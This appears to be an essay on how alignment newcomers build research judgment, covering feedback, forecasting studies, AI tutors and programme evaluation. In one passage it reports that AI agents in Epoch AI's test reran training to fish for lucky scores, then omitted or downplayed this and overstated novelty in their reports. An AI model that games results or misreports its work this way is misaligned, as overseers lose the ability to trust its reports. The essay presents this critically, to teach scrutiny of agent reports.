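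People who learn by working closely with an expert will pick up the expert's mistakes too. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi says that apprentices can absorb a master's hidden rules only by imitating the master somewhat uncritically. The Glasgow physicists could safely trust Checkhov because the crystal would eventually show whether he was right. A team could get some of the same protection by starting newcomers on experiments with a known answer, such as finding a goal that another colleague has planted in a model, so that the result can prove the senior researcher wrong.

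## Learning research judgment from slow and sparse feedback

Newcomers who search for a goal planted in a model find out within days whether they were right. With most research decisions they wait much longer, and with some they never find out. Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that slow feedback is the main reason research taste is hard to learn, and he advises newcomers to begin with projects that take a few days.

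### Nanda's account of research taste

Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent helps, and he divides it into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result looks wrong. A conceptual framework, such as knowing how a transformer works and what a probe can and can't show, lets a researcher check that feeling. A sense of the big picture means knowing what others have tried and which open problems matter. Conviction keeps people going when experiments fail, but Nanda warns that most people become confident well before their intuitions are any good.

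Newcomers can get much of the framework and the big picture from reading and conversation, but intuition takes examples. Nanda compares it to a neural network that starts with poor settings and needs a lot of varied data. Researchers may learn within minutes or days whether they debugged a program or interpreted a graph correctly, and they usually learn within days if an experiment was badly designed. But it can take months or years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, so a researcher may get a hundred lessons in experimental design for every few in choosing problems. Nanda also finds that taste from other fields often carries over poorly, so even experienced engineers may need this training.

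He advises newcomers to learn more from each decision and to find more decisions to learn from. He suggests they write down what they expect and why before running an experiment. After each project, they review whether any failure came from a bad idea, careless work or bad luck. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, they guess the answer and the reasoning. If they guess wrong, they paraphrase the mentor's argument until the mentor agrees they understand it.

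Another alignment researcher interviewed Nanda and several others about what able newcomers get wrong, and came to a similar view. If a proof takes four steps, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time will complete it on 41% of attempts, while someone who picks it 60% of the time will complete it on only 13%. Modest differences in judgment can therefore produce large differences in output. The interviewer also estimated that a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, whereas a large experiment can take a month to test one. By that estimate, a mentor's feedback is about 7,000 times faster, which makes it very useful if the mentor is usually right.

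### When to trust an expert's intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on these conditions.

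Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases, then used those cues to train new nurses. Several of the cues were not yet in the medical literature. At the other extreme, experts who forecast political events many years ahead did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

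Kahneman and Klein add two warnings that apply to senior researchers. The first is that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because an unskilled intuition feels the same as a skilled one. The second is that expertise is usually uneven. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and may not notice where their skill ends.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician famous for predicting typhoid. He felt patients' tongues before making his forecast, and his unwashed hands gave them the disease. Each new case made him surer of his skill. More experience doesn't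 correct this kind of error, because the cases people learn from differ systematically from the ones they need to judge.

The same researcher can face kind and wicked environments in a single week:

| Decision | Usual wait for feedback | How the feedback can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | Minutes to days | People look for bugs when a result disappoints them, and miss bugs that improve it |
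| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks | A badly designed test can still give clear, impressive numbers |
| Choosing an agenda against a risk that has not yet occurred | Years, if it comes at all | Papers, citations and job offers arrive first, whether or not the work reduces the risk |

Debugging mostly gives quick, clear feedback, because the program either crashes or runs, and a wrong guess about the cause wastes an hour. But researchers who check only disappointing results never learn how many of their good results came from bugs. A team can correct this by having newcomers check a few randomly chosen good results as thoroughly as they would check disappointing ones.

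Experimental design is a kind learning environment when a bad design produces obviously muddled results. The Alice experiment is badly designed but wouldn't produce such results. Its detector might well flag 95% of the wrong answers, which would encourage its designer to build another test like it. Only a critical colleague, or a later test on a model that deceives strategically, would reveal the flaw.

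Feedback is least helpful for learning to choose a research agenda. Suppose a team works on deceptive alignment for ten years and no AI system turns against its developers. The team's work may have prevented a disaster, another safeguard may have done so, or the systems may never have had goals that would lead them to turn against their developers. The team can't tell from its own experience which explanation is right. It also has to apply what it learns from today's models to later ones, which may differ in ways that make those lessons invalid.

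Some research agendas are better guesses than others. An agenda usually depends on some claims that people can check within months, such as whether a probe built for one model works on its successor, and a newcomer can develop judgment about those claims. Nobody has had much chance to develop judgment about whole agendas, so a senior researcher's strong feeling about one deserves less weight than their feeling that a graph looks wrong.

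### Ninety projects to tell two researchers apart

Suppose that half of one researcher's projects succeed, and 30% of another's. This is a big difference in taste, and one might expect a team to notice it quickly. The number of projects *n* that it needs to see from each of them is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% error level, meaning the team would wrongly see a difference between two equally good researchers 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The square brackets contain the variation due to luck, and the last term is the square of the gap between the two success rates. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of projects needed.

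At the pace of a MATS fellowship, about four projects a year, 90 projects would take more than 22 years. If the team already knew that such researchers usually succeed 30% of the time, comparing one person with that figure would still take about 44 projects, or 11 years.

After ten projects each, the weaker researcher will have done at least as well as the stronger one about a quarter of the time. Teams can form an opinion before the results are statistically significant. But if a manager thinks a new hire is equally likely to have a 30% or a 50% success rate, five successes in ten projects should raise the probability of the 50% rate to only about 70%.

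The same arithmetic limits what people can learn about themselves. Someone who changes how they choose projects and has two successes in a row has learned very little about whether the change helped. People are bad at judging how little a few results show unless they do the calculation. Kahneman and Klein recall a 1969 study in which expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition.

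Shorter projects help a lot. Someone who does one a week can finish 90 in under two years, which supports Nanda's advice to start small. It's less clear that someone who has learned to pick good one-week projects can also pick good three-year ones.

### Getting more feedback from the same years

A project that ends in a single success or failure might contain 20 experiments, and newcomers can predict the result of each. To tell someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time takes about 80 predictions each. That is four projects' worth, or about a year. (The real number is higher, because predictions within a project tend to be right or wrong together.)

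Giving a probability is better still. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Newcomers who often say 80% but are right half the time will soon see their overconfidence in their scores.

A prediction can fail because of where its threshold was set, even when the result supports the idea being tested. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had AI agents propose experiments and set a numerical threshold for each in advance. Four of the experiments tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea, but only the three proposals with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed. The fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed.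 After each experiment, a newcomer should therefore record whether the prediction came true and, separately, whether the result supports the idea.

Newcomers can get more feedback by forecasting the results of other people's projects. They can predict a paper's findings before reading them, but journals publish few failures. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem in finance, where companies close their worst funds and investors who look at the surviving funds overestimate past returns. A team's own projects are a better sample because they include the failures. If ten colleagues each start four projects a year, a newcomer who writes a forecast for every one gets 40 outcomes a year.

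That still leaves out the projects nobody ran. People tend to avoid whatever went badly the first time, so they never find out if they were just unlucky. AI agents now make it much easier to try the neglected options when the experiments are small. Kanke had agents carry out every proposal, including those the proposing agent ranked last. Having one agent propose five experiments from a recent paper and another carry them out cost about $15 on average. A newcomer could rank five ideas, have agents test them all, and find out by the next day whether the first choice was the most useful. But each experiment had to fit into 45 minutes on one chip, so this gives no practice in choosing a long project.

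Researchers who pool their records can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Twenty researchers who each finish four projects a year produce 80 outcomes annually. If half of the projects began with a week-long pilot, and those succeeded 50% of the time while the others succeeded 30% of the time, a little over two years of records would be enough to detect the difference. The comparison would be misleading if people ran pilots mainly for ideas they already doubted, so the team would ideally assign pilots at random.

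Kahneman and Klein give a reason to think such records could be useful. When cues are weak, simple statistical rules usually match or beat experts, because statistical analysis can detect faint patterns and a rule applies them consistently. But a rule needs many similar cases and stable conditions. Alignment has few comparable projects, and a pattern found in 2024's models may not hold for 2026's.

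None of this produces timely feedback on an agenda. For large plans, Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's "premortem", in which the team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. They then share their reasons, starting with the leader. This makes it easier to voice doubts before people commit to the plan. A newcomer also hears which failures experienced colleagues fear, but can't learn from the exercise whose fears are justified.

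### Experiments on predicting research results

If experience alone taught people to predict what works, experts should be good at it, and several experiments have tested whether they are. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) showed people and language models two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. It described two AI research ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks.

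Successors followed in 2026. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas and asked language models which idea in each pair would score higher on a particular benchmark. *SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments in the natural sciences.

| Experiment | Human experts | Language models |
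|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, real or altered abstract | 63.4% | 81.4% on average |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs of ideas about language models | 48.9% by majority vote | 64.4% for a specially trained system |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 test pairs | Not tested | 77.1% for a small trained model, 61.1% for GPT-5 |
| *SciPredict*, natural-science experiments | About 20% | Some slightly above the experts |

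The percentages aren't all directly comparable, because guessing doesn't always produce the same score. Someone guessing at random on Luo's or Wen's task would be right half the time. But Wen and Mule showed their models each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so a model guessing at random would score 25%.

The 25 experts in Wen and colleagues' study had published 18.6 papers each on average, and most had published on the topic they judged. Five experts considered each pair of ideas for about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised accuracy only to 60%. Wen and colleagues also report that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work tended to mislead the experts.

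With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be between 35% and 63%. Nine minutes with a summary is also a poor match for how researchers choose projects, since they normally read related work and try a small version first. The result is still hard to reconcile with the belief that years in a field teach people to predict reliably what will work.

The same system got 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs after training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes, while the underlying model got about 51% without that training. So the environment does contain usable cues, which is Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The experts probably lacked the second, since nobody gets to see the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons.

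A team could try giving people that practice. At nine minutes a pair, a newcomer could judge 200 pairs in about 30 hours, the length of BlueDot's course, and see the answer after each one. Wen and colleagues trained only models, so we don't know whether people would improve. Their results suggest that newcomers should learn the field first, because the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker model with older knowledge, rose only from 45.0% to 53.7% after training on the same examples.

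The skill may also be narrow. Mule and colleagues trained their model on language benchmarks, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7% on tests from other fields, such as speech synthesis. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the pattern looks like the patchy expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe in people.

The human experts in *SciPredict* were good at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they had judged impossible to answer without running the experiment. The models couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart in this way. Knowing which results are predictable is valuable in itself, because a researcher can skip those experiments.

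Kanke's study comes closest to a researcher's real decisions, though it tested only AI agents. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments, forecast the results and ranked their own proposals. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), against 0.240 for using the success rate on the other papers. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was also the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the first experiment the agent had written down worked about as well. The agents could predict results to some extent, but there was little sign that this helped them choose experiments. The same may be true of people, but the study had no human comparison group.

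### What benchmark predictions leave out

These tests don't check whether the benchmark measures the right thing, which an alignment researcher often has to ask. Someone who could predict every score would know that a detector will pass the Alice test, but might still not see that the test doesn't measure scheming. The second newcomer, by contrast, might have no idea what the score would be.

Researchers who predict results well can also choose uninformative experiments. A researcher could get a high prediction score by running only experiments with obvious outcomes. If a researcher is 95% sure how a yes-or-no experiment will turn out, the result carries, on average, less than a third as much information as one the researcher considers a coin toss. Emergent misalignment was worth studying partly because experts failed to predict it.

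Kanke's results show something like this trade-off. In 25% of the sound experiments by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the result met the threshold the model had set, compared with 52% for two Claude models. This is partly because the GPT models set stricter thresholds. But the GPT models proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers thought went beyond the paper and were not obvious. It is debatable which pair showed better taste, because the reviewers more often recommended a larger study after the Claude models' experiments.

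Predicting results is still part of the research taste that alignment needs. A team that can foresee which methods will fail saves months and can choose questions closer to its own threat model. Useful predictions include whether a probe trained on planted lies will detect a model's spontaneous lies, whether an effect will survive a control with unrelated training data, and whether it will appear in the next model. A newcomer who predicts such results better than colleagues has learned something useful. Judging whether a question is worth answering is a separate skill, and so far the main way to check that judgment is to ask other researchers.

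### What a mentor's approval is evidence of

Learning to guess a mentor's answers teaches a newcomer to agree with the mentor, and how useful that is depends on how often the mentor is right. Suppose a mentor picks the better of two experiments 70% of the time, and a newcomer makes the same choice as the mentor 80% of the time, with the mismatches falling at random. The newcomer will pick the better experiment 62% of the time. If the mentor is right only half the time, the newcomer will also be right half the time, no matter how often they agree.

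Agreement among several experts can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues report that their experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, about as often as conference reviewers do, although the majority did no better than chance. Even that figure overstates their agreement, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

Several recent tests of taste in AI models measure agreement too. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) asked models to choose between the next step that a paper's authors had recommended and one taken from a similar paper. The models picked the authors' suggestion in both orderings of the options 45.0% to 67.5% of the time, and people in a small pilot picked it in 61.1% of their answers. Trehan and Chopra call the authors' choice a reference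 point rather than the correct answer. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' proposals with what research communities published the following year. Sharing a community's blind spots would help a model score well on that measure.

Researchers in Klein's field often identify experts by asking people's colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this only if evidence links the colleagues' consensus to objective success. Fire crews, for example, can see how far a fire spread. Alignment researchers have similar evidence for debugging and for many experiments, so a mentor's approval of that work is decent evidence that the work is right. For research agendas, they have mostly each other's opinions, and repeated ratings of a junior researcher by senior colleagues would have the same weakness.

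Mentors can also make their own forecasts come true. A project that the mentor likes gets more meetings, more compute, better collaborators and a favourable review. When it succeeds, the mentor and the newcomer both conclude that the mentor has good taste. A team could test this by occasionally giving a project that the mentor doubts the same support for two weeks, then asking someone who doesn't know the mentor's opinion to judge the result.

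Newcomers should also be a little wary of the reasons they practise repeating, because skilled people often don't know which cues guide them. Mule and colleagues found a similar problem in a model they trained to explain its predictions. The predictions were right about 71% of the time, but the explanations sometimes justified a choice on the grounds that the idea was more recent, though the descriptions included no dates. A mentor can likewise give good advice but the wrong reason for it, so newcomers should check the stated reason against the mentor's next few decisions before adopting it as a rule.

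## Language-model tutors for learning the alignment literature

Newcomers can question a language model at any time, while most have only an hour or two a week with a mentor. A model can explain a paper, mark an answer or argue against an idea. Several randomised trials have measured what people learn with this kind of help. The trials covered subjects such as school maths, physics and programming, not alignment, and mostly tested material with right answers, so they are better evidence about gaining knowledge than about developing research taste.

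### Stampy, general assistants and course tutors

Stampy, a chatbot for people who want to learn about AI safety, uses a library of papers, articles and blog posts on the subject to answer questions. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up, and suggests checking the sources it links to. Stampy's developers have experimented with three levels of difficulty and added short definitions that appear when a reader hovers over a technical term.

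Many newcomers give a paper to a general assistant and ask for an explanation, as most of the students BlueDot interviewed in 2024 had done. Some assistants also have a setting meant for learning. Anthropic mentions a learning mode in its programming tool Claude Code and a study mode in ChatGPT.

It is unclear whether any AI safety course had its own tutor by late 2026. None of the blog posts that BlueDot Impact (2026) published in roughly the first half of the year mentions a tutor in its title, but a course could easily add a tutor without announcing it. One post argues that participants in the project sprint should "vibe-code" their projects, meaning they describe what they want and let an AI write the code.

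### How retrieval works and where it fails

Stampy uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The developers' software first cuts each document in the library into fixed-size chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.

Suppose a newcomer asks whether debate between AI systems helps people supervise them. The software turns the question into a vector too and finds the chunks with the closest vectors. It pastes those chunks into a prompt with the question and instructions for citing sources. The model then writes an answer, which the site displays with links to the documents.

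Retrieving chunks of papers for the model lets it use work it never saw in training, and lets the reader check the answer. But a chunk may end in the middle of an argument. For example, Rohin Shah's team at DeepMind favours debate, provided that refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. If that condition falls in the next chunk, the answer may make the team seem more confident than it is.

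A close match also shows only that a passage is on the right topic. Arguments for and against debate use much the same words, so the software may retrieve either. The model might then cite Kenton and colleagues' experiment as evidence that debate doesn't work, even though their discouraging result applied to only one set-up. The link would lead to a real paper on debate, and a reader who didn't open it would have no reason to suspect the error.

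For someone trying to develop judgment, a tutor's worst mistake may be merging two authors' positions. Shah, for example, is less pessimistic than many others in the field about the goals that AI systems will end up with. A model given a passage from each side might write that researchers expect these goals to be bad but are unsure. Neither side holds that view, and the newcomer wouldn't learn that there is a disagreement.

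The library includes forum posts only if they have enough reader votes, so an unpopular objection may be missing. At least one user found that the library had not kept up with new material, and a chatbot with an old library could still recommend adding alignment research to models' training data.

Newcomers can avoid some of these mistakes by asking about one author at a time. For any claim they plan to rely on, they should open the source, find the sentence that supports it, and check whose view it is and what conditions apply. Giving a general assistant the whole paper avoids missing chunks, but the assistant can still misread the paper.

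### Nanda's advice

In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda said that people entering a field without using language models are making a mistake. He also thinks learners often use the models too passively. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper can't easily tell whether they have understood it. Nanda recommends asking the model for exercises and questions, answering them, and then asking what was wrong or missing. He often summarises a whole paper in his own words and asks the model for comments.

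Models tend to hold back criticism of the user. Nanda gets around this by writing prompts in which criticism is what would please the user. For example, he might tell the model that a friend wrote the text and will be sad if anyone holds back. The feedback on one of his own blog posts included a section on "Slight Smugness". For important questions, he asks several models, then has one of them assess the strengths and weaknesses of all the answers.

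A harsh prompt makes a model more critical, but a model prompted to find serious flaws will probably report some even in a good plan. A newcomer can test for this by giving the same model a plan that the team already knows is sound. If the criticism is just as strong, the model's criticism of the newcomer's plan is little evidence that the plan is flawed.

### The school, physics and programming trials

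*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group used a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a control group had only textbooks and notes.

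The chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group. According to PsyPost, students copied the chatbot's answers, though only 51% of those answers were right. A team that judges newcomers by the work they produce with AI could similarly overestimate how much they have learned.

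Harvard physicist Greg Kestin had a better result with a tutor he helped design for a university course. KQED reports that the tutor was instructed to give away one step at a time, never put the full solution in a single message, and encourage students to try a problem first. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), students learned more with the tutor than in classes where they solved problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. The trial shows that a tutor can beat good teaching on standard physics material, where its designers knew the right answers in advance.

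*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the study closest to a new engineer's situation. Shen, then an Anthropic fellow, and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

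The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. This is worrying for alignment teams because newcomers increasingly check code that AI agents have written, and employers already complain that juniors accept it too readily. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be greater with agents, because people don't have to think about what to ask.

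They also watched recordings of the people with the assistant and sorted them into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
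| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, so those who used the assistant well didn't clearly learn more than people who worked without it. The groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin didn't assign anyone to a pattern, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

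### Later trials in 2026

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied people using a newer model, GPT-5, for simple fraction problems. The model had the correct solutions in its prompt, so its accuracy was not an issue. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, people who lost access to the AI after 11 problems solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. In the earlier experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more problems at the end (20% against 11%), but the later one didn't clearly confirm this.

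The harm was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had access to the AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, far more than the control group, which had also worked without AI. The people who chose each approach must therefore have differed in other ways, and those differences may explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

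In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary, unrestricted AI can help students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI and were given a GPT-4o account. Students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, though cheating on that test might account for up to a third of the gain. A week later, on a test without AI, they still scored 5.1 points higher.

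Students most often used the model to explain concepts. Those who mainly did this seemed to keep more of their gains than those who had it do the writing, but the groups were too small to be sure. Students with AI access didn't rate their knowledge higher than those without it. Students without access guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the real effect, so newcomers' impressions of how much a tutor teaches them may be unreliable.

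The evidence on what makes a tutor work is more mixed than the Turkish and Harvard trials suggest. A revised version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews 14 randomised trials. In Munich, neither a purpose-built programming tutor nor plain ChatGPT improved students' scores on a later test. In Nottingham, giving students brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn didn't help. Making students work alone before they get help is not always better. In a Berlin trial of a tutor based on an economics textbook, students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with the textbook alone, while those who had to read for ten minutes first scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that may be due to chance.

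The most plausible explanation for these mixed results is that people learn what they practise. Learners who ask a model to explain a difficult passage still have to understand and remember it for the test, but those who ask it to fix a bug don't practise debugging. This fits the results from Turkey and the programming study, but much of the evidence is weak because it compares people who chose how to use the model. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of a statistics course, students who used guided help scored 23 points higher on one unaided quiz than students who used no AI, but the groups depended on the students' own behaviour, and the difference on the final exam was uncertain.

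Most of these trials used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should help people who ask for explanations but won't necessarily help those who copy answers, since the answers in the GPT-5 experiments were already correct. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and the stronger ChatGPT-4.

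### What a tutor can do for research taste

A tutor can supply some of the practice that builds research taste. It can wait to discuss a paper's results until the newcomer has written down a prediction, ask what would change the newcomer's mind, or defend an agenda the newcomer dislikes. A senior colleague could do this better but rarely has time for every paper.

Asking a tutor which research is worth doing is much riskier. Even the best model in *TASTE* often disagreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better. A model may also favour whichever idea the newcomer seems to like, so a newcomer who presents the Alice experiment with obvious enthusiasm could easily mistake the model's praise for independent support. Such mistakes are hard to catch because a research agenda has no answer key like the one in a physics textbook.

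### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

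On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that fell outside the task. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

The models' reports gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human method in training, got the best score by partly reimplementing it and didn't mention where the idea came from.

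A small number of reruns can create a false result. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and both score 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. Someone who runs the new method ten times and reports only the best score will report about 51.5 on average, which looks like progress next to a single run of the old method.

A newcomer reading an agent's research report has to ask how many runs there were, whether both methods had the same training time, and whether someone had already published the idea. Checking each sentence won't be enough, because every sentence may be true, so the newcomer also needs to see the logs and know the earlier work. Newcomers could practise this by reading an agent's report and deciding whether they believe it before their team shows them the full list of runs.

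Epoch AI's results show that a model can describe a method fluently and in detail when the method does almost nothing. They don't show how often tutors mislead people, because an agent trying to raise a score has a reason to exaggerate that a tutor explaining a paper doesn't have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology newsletter article based on two case studies, also warns that success on tasks with easily checked answers is weak evidence of success in open-ended research.

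### A 90-minute study session

Suppose a newcomer wants to study the research behind ARENA's steering exercise, in which researchers found a vector that makes a model behave badly or well.

For the first 15 minutes, the newcomer reads only the question and the method, without AI. The researchers took their vector from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The newcomer has to estimate how likely it is that removing the same vector will also fix a model fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and writes "30%, because different bad data probably changes the model in different ways".

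The newcomer spends the next 25 minutes on the results and can ask the assistant about any unclear term or step. The Berlin trial gives no reason to limit these questions. The vector did work on the other model, so the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49. The newcomer writes down which assumption was wrong before asking the assistant why the vector worked.

The newcomer then closes the paper and spends 20 minutes explaining it to the assistant from memory and answering five questions about it. The assistant has to support each correction by quoting a sentence from the paper, which the newcomer looks up. If the assistant claims, for instance, that ordinary training also produces this vector, the newcomer should find that the experiments used models fine-tuned on bad advice.

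Next, the newcomer spends 15 minutes having the assistant argue the other side. One possible objection is that removing the vector simply damages the model, which then gives vague answers that a scoring model rates as harmless. The newcomer decides whether this objection would change the conclusion, works out what to measure to test it, and checks whether the researchers already measured it.

In the last 15 minutes, the newcomer thinks of three follow-up experiments and ranks them, with a reason for each, before showing them to the assistant. The newcomer then opens a new conversation, lists the experiments in random order without saying whose they are, and asks for the best case for and against each one, but not for a winner. The newcomer can change the ranking afterwards, but has to write down which argument changed it. At the next team meeting, a colleague ranks the same three experiments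 before seeing the newcomer's ranking or the assistant's comments, and the two discuss where they differ.

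## An audit of seventeen training programmes, and how taste could be measured

Most of the trials of AI tutors compared students who had the tutor with students who didn't. The programmes that train alignment researchers have published no such comparison. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 of these programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Thomas-Walters used AI to find each programme's published figures on its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

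| What a programme might publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Programmes may have findings they haven't published, so the zeros don't prove that nobody has looked. Thomas-Walters adds that every programme that discusses what would have happened without it relies on participants' own reports. BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 students is a partial exception, because its staff also compared students' later jobs with the plans in their applications.

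The best-funded programmes tended to share the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot has raised $35 million but gives no method for its 25% claim. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggests that AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment because it had trouble raising money, while richer programmes had little reason to. If so, funders could get better evidence by asking for it. The audit has already had some effect. ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, published an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and it aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

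### How selecting strong applicants can look like training them

Suppose a fellowship accepts 100 of its 1,000 applicants. Two years later, 75% of those it accepted work in AI safety, compared with 20% of the 900 it turned down. Selection could explain much of this gap, because the fellowship chose people who had published, knew researchers in the field and badly wanted the work, and such people often find jobs anyway. If 65 of the 100 would have entered the field without the fellowship, it made the difference for ten people. That accounts for 10 points of the 55-point gap, and selection explains the other 45.

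Thomas-Walters sees a hint of this at MATS, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined would probably have found a way into the field, though being willing to work unpaid doesn't get anyone a mentor. People also tend to apply when they have already decided to change career, so many would have moved within a year or two anyway. For the same reason, some of the gains in ARENA's self-ratings might have come from studying at home.

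Even a job that someone got because of a programme may add little to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026, so employers filling junior posts probably have other good candidates. Selection can still save employers some of the work of finding good people, which is a reason to fund a good selection process but doesn't show that participants learned anything.

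### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, a method called regression discontinuity. Programmes already score their applicants and keep their contact details, so they could do this for past cohorts without changing how they select people.

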